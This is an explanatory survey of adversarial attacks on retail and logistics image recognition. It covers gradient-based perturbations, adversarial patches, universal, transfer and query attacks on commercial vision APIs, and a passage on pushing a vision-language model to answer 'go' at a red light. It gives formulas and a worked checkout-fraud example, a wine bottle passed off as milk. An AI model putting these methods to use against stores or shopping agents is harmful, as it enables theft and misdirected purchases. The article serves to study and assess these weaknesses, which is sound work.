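# Adversarial Examples Against Commercial Image Recognition in Retail and Logistics

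## What is an adversarial example, and how can one reach a retail system?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still read it correctly. The input is usually an image or an object in front of a camera. Shops, online marketplaces and freight companies use such models to charge customers, count stock, rank products and inspect loads, so an error can cost someone money or goods.

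A smart cart is a shopping trolley whose cameras recognise products and add them to the bill. *X-Detect* (Hofman, Giloni and colleagues, 2023), a study of smart-cart security, gives a hypothetical example of how a dishonest customer might try to cheat one. The customer sticks a small printed pattern on a bottle of wine. The cart's model detects the bottle but labels it as a carton of milk, so the cart charges the price of milk. Anyone glancing into the basket would still see wine with a sticker on it.

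A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. The change an attacker makes to those numbers is called the perturbation. Researchers usually cap it with a perturbation budget, ε, so that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i, where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. A common budget is 8 out of 255, about 3% of the range. An attacker can change every pixel value by up to that much, and most people would not notice.

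The sticker on the wine bottle is an adversarial patch, a visible printed or pasted area whose pattern the attacker has optimised to mislead a model (the next section explains how). The attacker can change the pixels inside the patch by any amount but leaves the rest of the image as it was. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, write the patched picture as (1 − m)·x + m·p, where x is the original picture, p is the patch, and m is a mask that equals 1 where the patch sits and 0 everywhere else. They associate faint perturbations mostly with testing models, and patches with attacks in physical places. That seems right for a shop, but it is less true of an online marketplace, where the seller supplies the image file and can change every pixel slightly.

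### What the models output, and what hangs on it

The simplest model in commercial use is the classifier. It takes a whole image, scores each label on a fixed list, and outputs the label with the highest score. A camera above a produce scale might use one to distinguish apples from bananas, and the label then determines the price per kilogram.

A checkout camera usually has several products in view, so it needs an object detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it. In the detectors that Na and colleagues describe, each candidate box has a position, a score for whether it contains any object, and a score for each product class. Where boxes overlap, the software keeps only the one with the highest score. An attacker can try to manipulate either kind of score.

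Adding up the boxes gives a shopping list. Wei, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *RPC*, a dataset of checkout photographs, define automatic checkout as predicting how many of each catalogue product appear in a picture of the counter. Their main measure counts a picture as correct only if the entire list is correct. Their checkout pictures contain about 12 items on average, so a system that got 99% of items right, with independent errors, would still make a mistake on roughly one list in nine, even without an attacker. One odd line on a receipt is therefore poor evidence of an attack. Detectors pointed at shelves are used to count stock, and a product they miss can look like an empty shelf.

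Embedding search uses a model to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar images lie close together. The system then returns the stored products nearest to the new image, without needing a fixed list of labels. In an online shop, the results are ranked, and a product's rank affects who sees it. The technique also works inside stores. In *Connecting Stores From Edge to Cloud*, McIntosh describes how Instacart's Caper Cart uses visual retrieval from its side cameras to work out which products are on the shelf and where the cart is.

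A vision-language model takes images and text as input and responds with text or actions. With access to a browser and a means of payment, it becomes a shopping agent, and misreading a picture may lead it to make a purchase. How often this can happen depends partly on which agents retailers allow. International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026) describes Amazon blocking third-party agents such as Meta's Muse, while Walmart allows approved agents within limits that the customer sets.

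Commercial products often combine several types of model. The Caper Cart runs one image encoder on the cart for speed and a vision-language encoder in the cloud for context, then combines their embeddings to identify what the shopper did. An attack that defeats a single detector in a laboratory may or may not work against the combined system.

### From the camera to the receipt

A typical production system processes an image in several steps before the result changes a price. The table lists these steps and marks the ones where an outsider can interfere.

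| Stage | What happens | What an outsider can touch |
|---|---|---|
| Capture or upload | A camera films a basket, shelf or parcel, or a seller uploads a photo | The object and its surroundings, or the uploaded file |
| Encoding | Software compresses the picture, often as JPEG or video, and loses some fine detail | Nothing directly |
| Resizing | Software crops or shrinks the picture to the size that the model accepts | Nothing directly |
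| Model | The model returns labels, boxes, an embedding or text | Nothing directly, though the answer may be visible |
| Business rule | Other software looks up a price, applies a threshold, compares a weight or calls an attendant | Any other evidence that the rule uses, such as a barcode |

The encoding and resizing steps matter a great deal to an attacker who can make only small changes to an image, because they alter a perturbation tuned to exact pixel values before it reaches the model. A large printed patch is less vulnerable to compression but more vulnerable to glare, a bad angle or a hand in front of it.

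The business rule matters just as much. A full wine bottle weighs roughly 200 grams more than a litre carton of milk, so if the cart has a scale and its software checks the weight against the recognised product, the sticker in the opening example fails even though it fooled the model. A study that measures only the model's output would count the same attempt as a success.

How much an attacker can do also depends on their role. A seller controls the exact value of every pixel in a listing photo, but not what the marketplace does to the file afterwards. A shopper controls the surface of a product and how it lies in the basket, but has little control over the cameras, the lighting or the other goods in view. A shipper controls the outside of a parcel or, for a camera that checks how full a trailer is, the inside of the trailer.

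None of these people normally controls the numbers that enter the model. Many published experiments give the attacker this control because it makes tests quick and repeatable. The researcher computes a perturbation and feeds the result straight into the network. These experiments show how fragile the model is, but they are a weak guide to what a shopper with a printer could achieve and a somewhat better guide to what a seller could achieve.

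### The vocabulary of attacks

The standard terms come largely from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Adversarial examples fall under evasion attacks, which alter a model's input after training. Poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training itself, are a separate subject. An evasion attacker needs what NIST calls testing data control, the power to change what the deployed model receives. The wine thief and the marketplace seller both have this power, though to very different degrees.

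The taxonomy also classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows, from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and under the strict NIST definition also the training data. Few shoppers know that much, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that white-box attacks are studied mainly to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. This attacker can improve an image by querying the target model repeatedly (a query attack), or prepare it on a surrogate model that the attacker can inspect and hope that it also works on the target (a transfer attack). Gray-box covers everything in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

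An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat. NIST classes adaptive attacks as white-box, while Hofman and colleagues list them separately, as a level above white-box at which the attacker also knows the defender's settings. The distinction is useful in practice because an attacker may well learn that a store uses a patch detector without seeing the weights of its product model.

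A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong answer, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer. Theft at a checkout falls between the two. A thief stealing wine can succeed if the system mistakes it for any cheap product, such as milk, but an untargeted attack could make the system mistake it for something more expensive, such as champagne.

Against an object detector there are three possible effects, and Na and colleagues work out what each could do to a store without staff:

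- A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object. The wine never reaches the bill.
- A creating attack makes it report an object that is not there, which corrupts the inventory or triggers a discount that nobody intended.
- An altering attack leaves the box in place and changes the label, so the customer pays the wrong price. The wine sold as milk is of this kind.

Papers name these effects differently. Hofman and colleagues use "creation attack" when a detector finds an object correctly but gives it the wrong class, which Na and colleagues call altering. Hofman and colleagues call hiding "disappearance" and use "illusion attack" when a detector reports an object that doesn't exist. Readers shouldn't compare success rates for "creation" across the two papers, because the term refers to a different effect in each.

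### Which sensors automated checkout uses in 2026

Whether the wine sticker could work depends on what else the system measures, and older descriptions of this are unreliable. Na and colleagues write that Amazon replaced depth cameras and weight sensors with ordinary colour cameras in 2023. Amazon's own account of Just Walk Out, its system for stores where customers leave without stopping at a till, does not fit that date. Amazon's *What is Just Walk Out technology, and how does it work?*, which is undated but cites figures up to May 2025, lists overhead cameras, a 3D map of the store, the product catalogue, and weight sensors "for added precision" on small items.

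The shift to cameras alone seems to be more recent. Amazon's *The Evolution of Just Walk Out technology*, also undated, describes a 2024 model that combined cameras with weight sensors, and a newer one that uses only cameras and matches or sometimes exceeds its performance. The newer model uses video from many cameras over time, the store map and catalogue images. For difficult scenes, it goes back to look for more evidence before it writes the receipt. Neither account gives the number of stores on each version, so a given Just Walk Out store may or may not have shelf scales. Dropping the scales removes a check that a printed pattern cannot fool, but even if a patch works from one angle, the system still has views from other cameras and the item's whole history since it left the shelf.

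Clothing and other soft goods go through a different system. In 2025 Amazon brought updated exit lanes to 17 pilot locations. Cloth folds and stretches, which makes it hard for cameras to track, so the lanes read radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, small chips that respond to a radio signal and are unaffected by printed patterns.

Smart carts vary even more. NVIDIA, which supplies the Caper Cart's onboard computer, lists three cameras facing the basket, two facing the shelves, location sensors and a certified scale. The scale helps when hands or stacked goods block the cameras, but its reading takes one to three seconds to settle after each change, according to McIntosh, and a shopper can act in that time.

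Amazon's Dash Cart has moved away from recognising products by appearance. Fortune (2024) reported that the first carts used cameras to identify whatever the shopper picked up, while with newer ones the shopper holds the item in front of scanners that can read barcodes. The redesign that GeekWire covered in January 2026 uses computer vision to capture barcodes faster and has a built-in scale for fruit and vegetables. A cart that identifies products by barcode depends little on the label's appearance, so the wine sticker would have to interfere with the barcode reading instead.

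Several well-known deployments no longer exist. Amazon removed Just Walk Out from its large Fresh supermarkets in 2024 and said in January 2026 that it would close all its Go and Fresh stores. Fortune (2026) counted 14 Go stores among the closures, compared with more than 360 outside locations that buy the technology as a service. In Britain, Aldi ended its checkout-free trial in Greenwich in March 2026. Sainsbury's had already removed Amazon's system from a store in Holborn, according to Retail Systems' *Aldi ends London checkout-free store trial after three years*. New sites still open, but they are mostly small. VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus* (2026) reports a Just Walk Out shop at a technical college in September 2026.

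The more common arrangement is ordinary self-checkout with cameras added to watch it. Self-checkout handles 54% of transactions in the stores that have it, according to figures from the research group ECR Retail Loss that Scandit (2026) quotes in announcing a product of this type. *Coop kontrolliert Self-Checkout-Kunden per KI* (Kotas, 2026) describes AI cameras over the self-checkouts of Coop and Lidl in Switzerland. In Scandit's version, the barcode still sets the price, and the vision model looks for items that the customer did not scan. Fooling the model would suppress an alert rather than change the price, so the attack to worry about there is one that hides an item from the model.

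## How does a small change to an image alter what a model sees?

An image model is a long chain of arithmetic, so anyone who has a copy can calculate how slightly changing any pixel would affect its output. Most attacks start from that calculation. It uses the loss L(x, y), a number that measures how badly the model's output for image x fits the label y. For a classifier, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives y. If a cart's model gives "wine" a probability of 95%, the loss for "wine" is about 0.05, and if the probability falls to 15%, the loss rises to about 1.9.

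Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, ∇L. This gradient has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes every entry in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

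Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here y is the correct label. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Because the budget limits each value separately, the attacker loses nothing by also moving pixels that have only a weak influence. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images at a budget of a quarter of the pixel range. People can still read digits altered that much, because the originals are almost pure black and white.

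Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. Clipping moves any pixel value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 255, back to the nearest allowed value. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used an early version of the method that changed each value by 1 per step on the 0 to 255 scale. Later versions often start from several random points within ε of the original image and keep the best result.

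Both formulas above are untargeted. For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the desired wrong label into the loss and walks downhill:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ − α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y_target)))

If the target is "milk", each step changes the image so that the model gives "milk" a higher probability. Kurakin and colleagues wanted a targeted attack because untargeted attacks on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. In a shop, a similar error would be confusing one Merlot with another at the same price.

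The method doesn't depend on a fixed list of labels. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes a test in which PaliGemma 2, an open vision-language model, was given a photo of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. The loss was the gap between the model's scores for "stop" and "go". After four steps, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8, but after twenty, "go" led by 13.7 to 5.6. The same procedure could make the model answer "eject", a word an application's designer might never have planned for. The test assumed full access to the model.

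### Why tiny changes add up

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each of which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the score for "wine" minus the score for "milk" is linear, meaning that the model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results, and that every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. If each value can change by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, changing one value shifts this difference by at most about 0.00003.

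An attacker who knows the weights can move every value in the direction that hurts "wine", so that all the shifts add up:

150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values, which is about 388:

388 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.012

If the clean photo has a margin of 3 in favour of wine and there are only two labels, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−margin)) gives wine a probability of 95%. Random noise leaves it at 95%. The coordinated change lowers the margin to about −1.7 and the probability of wine to 15%. A coordinated change of 6 steps out of 255 would have been enough to put milk ahead.

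Goodfellow and colleagues generalize this sum. With n input values and weights of average size m, the score can move by ε·m·n, which grows with the size of the image even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They also trained networks on images with random noise of the same size as the attack, and the networks still misread 86% to 90% of the adversarial images. Training on images with ordinary shop camera noise is therefore unlikely to prepare a model for an attack.

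### Where the linear picture fails

Many deep networks use units that pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is linear only while the same units stay on, and its gradient changes each time a unit switches on or off.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, calculated exactly where these switches occur on the straight line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign version. The line crossed many linear pieces. On MNIST, the pieces were typically 1.36 times as dense along this line as along a line in a random direction. The gradient at the original image poorly approximated the gradients further along, with an average error above 250%. They conclude that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false.

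That means the worked example can't be taken literally for a deep network. The idea that many small pushes accumulate holds up better, because the attacker only needs enough of the signs to stay right along the way. The same fact also explains why recomputing the gradient helps. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. One step fooled the model on 49.2% of images, and ten smaller steps with the same budget of 16/255 fooled it on 99.6%.

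### Why do models have this weakness?

Accumulation explains how a small change can have a large effect, but not why training produces weights that allow it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that training produces these weights because it rewards any pattern that helps predict the label, including faint ones that people don't notice. They call such patterns non-robust features because a small perturbation can reverse them. A product recognition model might, for instance, learn the fine texture of the printing on one supplier's cartons.

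"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which researchers perturbed a training photo of a dog, for example, until a standard model labelled it "cat", and then filed it under "cat". They did this to the whole training set, choosing the wrong labels at random, so the labels looked like nonsense to a person. Then they trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photos with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories where guessing scores 10%, the new network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for training on the normal data. In a harder version, every photo in a category received the same wrong label, so the visible content of the pictures misled the network, but it still got 43.7% right. The perturbations must have contained patterns that help to recognise real cats.

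Some critics replied that this explanation is incomplete. Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the accuracy could come from ordinary visible features that had leaked into the relabelled data. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are simply bugs. Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be other causes too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the word "features" and examines the patterns across different training methods. A pattern that helped only one method would be closer to a shortcut than to a real property of cats.

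Another explanation is that models are trained on too little data. In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues analysed a simple mathematical model with two overlapping clouds of points. They showed that one example can be enough to tell the clouds apart accurately, but the number needed to still do so after the points are slightly altered grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. This theorem covers an idealised case and can't be used to calculate how many photos a supermarket would need. The relabelling experiment counts against the idea that models learn chance patterns in a small sample, since those patterns would not carry over to new photos. It is compatible with the idea that features that withstand small changes take more data to learn.

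The most recent work looks inside the network. A model represents each feature as a direction in an internal list of numbers. If it has more features than numbers, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and activating one feature partly activates others. Researchers call this packing superposition. The reading for feature j is then

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction. On ordinary images few features are active, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many of them slightly, all leaking the same way, which is the arithmetic of the wine example moved inside the network.

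Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 units. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and training the networks against attacks reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether training against attacks reduced superposition, and only through an indirect measure. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when a toy network had as many internal dimensions as classes. When they forced the network to compress its features, attacks closely followed the direction that the theory predicted.

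Stevinson and colleagues found more mixed results on photographs. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the theory predicts. When the network had to represent ten classes in two dimensions, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. With ten dimensions it fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Superposition can therefore cause the vulnerability but is not necessary for it, as Stevinson and colleagues say.

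These accounts may well be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that training against attacks makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack and so less interference. Still, Gorton and Lewis are right that no explanation is widely accepted. The work of Ilyas and colleagues matters most directly to retailers, because it means a model can score very well on a normal accuracy test by using the patterns that an attacker would reverse.

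### Are look-alike packages easier to confuse?

Packets of two flavours of the same crisps may have the same shape, colours and logo, and differ only in a strip of text and a small picture. If the model's scores for the two flavours are close, an attacker can make it choose the wrong one with a smaller change to the image. In the linear example, overturning a margin of 3 took 6 steps out of 255, and a margin of 1 would take only 2.

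Similar classes aren't necessarily easier to attack, because the weights matter as well as the margin. A model that told the two bags apart only by the strip of text would give weight to fewer pixels, so the attacker would have fewer small changes to add up. Whether similarity makes an attack easier therefore has to be measured.

*Measuring Dataset Granularity* (2019) provides the most direct measurement. It compares groups of 50 bird species, some made up of very similar species and others of well-separated ones. With the same network design and number of classes, the smallest perturbation that changed the label was more than twice as large for the well-separated species.

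In Nakka and Salzmann's (2020) *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features*, a network under attack mistook all four sample photos of a black-footed albatross for a closely related albatross because it was relying on the beak, which looks alike in both. On a set of 196 car models, an attack with a budget of just 2/255 cut another network's accuracy from 84.5% to 2.2%. A variant of this network, trained to keep the important features of different classes further apart, was 47.8% accurate at the same budget. This supports the idea that the closeness of those features is part of the cause, although the attacks ran for only ten steps, and a stronger attack might have lowered the 47.8% figure.

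The number of categories also matters, which is a concern for a shop with thousands of products. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that networks with more categories to distinguish were more vulnerable on three standard image sets. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports the same trend with the total held at 10,000 images, which suggests that the trend isn't simply due to more training images overall. Having fewer images per category could still explain it.

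Other results seem to suggest the opposite. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) cites work that attributes part of the vulnerability to coarse labels, such as one label for all dogs. In *Feature Averaging* (2024), networks trained on ten detailed labels were more robust than networks trained on only two broad ones when both had to make the same two-way decision.

The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because these studies count different errors. Detailed labels give an attacker more ways to make the exact label wrong, but a model trained on them may also learn more about what separates the broad groups. In a shop, a detailed catalogue would then make it easier to pass off an expensive wine as a cheap one but harder to pass it off as milk. This is an inference from results on birds, cars, digits and small photos. No published measurement seems to compare look-alike grocery packages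 with distinctive ones under the same attack.

### One perturbation for many images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, build one by going through a collection of photos. Whenever the current pattern fails to change a photo's label, they add the smallest adjustment that changes it, then clip the result to stay within the budget. They repeat this until the pattern works on enough of the collection.

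When limited to changing each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255, the patterns changed the label of 78% to 94% of 50,000 photos not used to build them, depending on the network. A pattern built from only 500 photos fooled GoogLeNet, one of these networks, on more than 30% of new photos, even though the network distinguishes 1,000 categories. These results are untargeted, meaning that the attacker did not choose the new labels, and the altered photos tended to end up under a few dominant ones.

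The same pattern can fool a model on both a photo of a teapot and one of a dog. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues propose an explanation based on decision boundaries, the surfaces where a model switches from one label to another. For each photo, they computed the shortest way across the nearest boundary. Many of these directions lay in a small shared set of dimensions. In one network, a random change of a fixed size fooled the model on 10% of photos. A random change of the same size within the shared dimensions fooled it on 38%, and the optimised universal pattern fooled it on 85%.

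A pattern like this would be convenient for a marketplace seller, who could compute it once and add it to every listing photo. Newer versions target the models behind image search. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes a single perturbation against CLIP, a family of models that embed images and captions in the same space. The perturbation is meant to work across different images, models, types of data and tasks.

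### Why the same alteration can fool different models

Transfer attacks can work because separately trained models share some weaknesses. The universal pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for the VGG-19 network changed the labels of more than half of the photos on each of the five other networks they tried.

Each of the main explanations above also accounts for transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change in the same direction causes errors in all of them. They tested this with a deep network and a simple linear classifier. When both misread an adversarial image made for the deep network, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues argue that models learn the same non-robust features because those features are in the data. They trained five network designs on the relabelled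 images, and attacks transferred most often to the designs that learned most from those images.

Stevinson and colleagues varied the similarity between models directly. In their toy networks, patterns in the training data determined how much the arrangement of features could vary. Only 5% of attacks transferred between networks with different arrangements, compared with 98% when the data forced nearly the same arrangement on all of them.

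Real models lie between these extremes, and a perturbation can also fit its surrogate too closely. The table gives the share of images misread in tests by Wang and colleagues. They prepared untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual size. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like ResNet-50, while ViT, a vision transformer, has a different internal design.

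| Attack prepared on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps, with gradients smoothed over earlier steps and nearby images | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% |

Increasing the number of steps from one to ten made the attack nearly perfect on the surrogate but less successful on the other models. The extra steps apparently exploited details peculiar to ResNet-50. Smoothing the gradients removes some of those details and keeps more of what the models have in common, which raised the success rate on ViT from 7.5% to 31.9%. Even the best attack in the table failed on about two thirds of the images when the target had a different design from the surrogate. A near-perfect success rate on a surrogate is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on a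 shop's own model.

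## Can commercial vision services be fooled without access to the model?

Researchers have fooled live image recognition services run by Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and others without access to their models. Reported success rates range from 8% to 100%, and much of that variation comes from differences in the tests' rules. Some tests let the attacker cover the picture in visible noise, and many counted any wrong answer as a success.

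Providers of commercial vision services keep their models on their own servers. A customer sends a picture through an application programming interface (API) and gets back labels, usually with a score for each. An attacker with only this access can't compute the gradient that the attacks described so far require. The remaining options are query attacks, which use the service's answers, and transfer attacks, which use the gradient of a surrogate model.

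### Learning from the service's answers

The obvious way to estimate a gradient is to change one pixel value at a time, send the picture and see how the score changes. With two queries per value, a colour picture of 299 × 299 pixels takes 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries for a single gradient, and an attack needs many gradients.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the values at once instead. Their method uses natural evolution strategies (NES), a way of optimising something without computing its gradient. The attacker draws a random noise pattern uᵢ and sends two pictures, one with a little of the pattern added and one with the same amount subtracted. If the first gets a higher score for the desired label, the pattern points at least partly in a useful direction. Averaging over n patterns gives the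 estimate

g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

where P is the score that the service returns for the desired label and σ sets the strength of the noise. The attacker then runs projected gradient descent with the signs of g in place of the true signs. A rough estimate is usually good enough.

Other query attacks search at random without using the gradient. *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) describes two. SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack) picks a random direction from a fixed set, such as changing one pixel value, then tries a small step each way and keeps the step if the score for the correct label falls. Square Attack starts with vertical stripes, because convolutional networks are sensitive to fine patterns, and then tries square-shaped changes in random places.

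Many services return scores for only a few labels. An attacker who wants a photo of wine labelled as milk has no score to raise if "milk" isn't among them. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues solve this by starting with a photo of milk and gradually turning it into the photo of wine, checking at each step that "milk" is still among the returned labels.

Services are hardest to fool when they return labels without scores. The attacker can send many copies of the picture, each with slight random noise, and count how often the service still returns the desired label. A picture that keeps the label "milk" in 40 of 50 noisy copies is further from the decision boundary than one that keeps it in 10. The attacker can use this count in place of the missing score, but each count takes 50 queries instead of one.

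Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues tested all three versions on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that they ran themselves. They used random target labels and a perturbation budget of ε = 0.05, or about 13 out of 255. With full scores, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and took a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its score, it succeeded on 93.6% and took 49,624 queries. With the top label alone, it succeeded on 90% and took 2.7 million queries.

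A shopper at a checkout gets one answer per item placed under the camera, so querying the checkout itself thousands of times is hardly practical. A marketplace seller who can upload photos and see which category the site assigns is closer to the label-only case.

### Preparing the image on other models

A transfer attack doesn't require any output from the target model. Using an ensemble of several surrogate models usually helps, because a change that fools all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one.

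*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports results for attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Averaged over the six tested models that never served as surrogates, images prepared on ResNet-50 alone caused an error 82% of the time, and images prepared on three surrogates did so 94% of the time. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong label, the rates were only 10% and 16%.

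The gap between untargeted and targeted attacks matters more to a shop than the gain from extra surrogate models, because a thief needs the system to mistake an item for a cheaper one.

Success also depends heavily on the budget. *GreedyPixel* (2025) compares several attacks at 4/255, a quarter of the budget above. Three that relied purely on transfer fooled a ResNet-50 classifier on only 8% to 20% of images, even though any wrong label counted as a success.

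### Early attacks on live services

Some of the first attacks on commercial machine learning were easier than they sound. Papernot and colleagues attacked Google's Cloud Prediction API, but as Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues point out, that service trained a model on data the customer supplied, and Papernot's team had supplied small datasets such as handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues later used an ensemble of surrogate models to attack Clarifai, a company that sells ready-made image recognition, but only 18% of their targeted examples worked.

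In December 2017 labsix, a group of MIT researchers, announced a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a general labelling service that Google had trained on its own data. labsix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017) describes the attack as the first of its kind that the group knew of. The service returned a varying number of labels, with scores that were not probabilities, so the group used the method that starts from a picture of the target. They began with a photo of a dog and altered it until it looked like a photo of skiers, which Google's service still labelled "dog" with a score of 91%.

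The demonstration used only one picture and allowed large pixel changes, up to ε = 0.1, or about 26 out of 255. The service also returned "snow" at 84% and "winter" at 67%, both correct for the skiers. Software that used only the top label would have misidentified the picture. Software that used the whole list might or might not have treated a dog in the snow as less likely.

In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) tested many more pictures on services from Baidu, Google, Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft. These services screen uploads for violence, pornography and politicians, so the results apply only indirectly to shops. They used 100 pictures of each kind and kept only those the service flagged correctly before any attack.

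They report a success rate of about 100% with very simple edits: adding noise, brightening the picture, or converting it to greyscale or to pure black and white. They increased the noise or brightness until the service's answer changed. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, defeated the pornography filters of Google, Amazon and Microsoft every time at a density of 0.1, or about one pixel in ten. A person could still tell what such a picture shows, so it fits the definition of an adversarial example, but the noise would be obvious.

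The more efficient attacks had mixed results. One changed more and more individual pixels, and its success rate ranged from 8% against Google's violence filter to 96% against Baidu's politician filter. Another painted over the subject, then restored as many pixels as it could without triggering the filter, and worked on 36% to 91% of pictures. Some of these percentages are based on very few pictures. Google's filter had recognised only 30 of the 100 violent pictures before the attack, so 8% is only two or three pictures.

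Li and colleagues also attacked Baidu's live animal classifier and found it harder to fool than three open models when the same number of pixels was altered. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the providers, who acknowledged them. The providers have had years to replace those models, so the figures from 2017 and 2019 are not a guide to current products.

### Newer tests on live services

Researchers have since attacked some of the same services with different methods. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) shows five transfer examples that Google Cloud Vision labelled as the attacker wanted, including one labelled as an American lobster with a confidence of 0.89. An earlier transfer method succeeded on only one of the five. In the *GreedyPixel* test, the attacker sent at most 400 queries per picture to Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition and changed up to 50 pixels, each by any amount.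 The score for the correct label fell, sometimes to zero.

Both give examples but no success rate for the live services. They are good evidence that the weakness persisted in models newer than those of 2017, but they give little indication of how often an attack on the newer models would work.

The gradient-guided sampling paper is more useful here because it measures accuracy before and after the attack. It tested the general labelling services of four Chinese providers with untargeted transfer examples at 16/255. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

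| Service | Correct on original photos | Correct on altered photos | Fall in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 81.3% | 15.7% | 81% |
| Tencent | 47.0% | 13.9% | 70% |
| Baidu | 48.5% | 10.9% | 78% |
| Huawei | 64.3% | 21.7% | 66% |

The attack removed between two thirds and four fifths of the correct answers. Raw error rates would overstate its effect. Tencent's service was wrong about 86% of the altered photos, but it was already wrong about 53% of the originals, probably in part because its labels don't match the ImageNet categories used for scoring.

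Baidu's service is a popular target. *DP-TRAE* (2025) starts with a perturbation prepared on a surrogate and then refines it with a limited number of queries. It misled the top three categories on 92% of 50 pictures. Many pictures had fooled the service before the queries ran out, so much of the success seems to come from the surrogate. With only 50 pictures, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) used 60 pictures on the same service and measured both how often the correct label no longer came first and how often it dropped out of the top five. The same attack can have quite different success rates under different rules like these.

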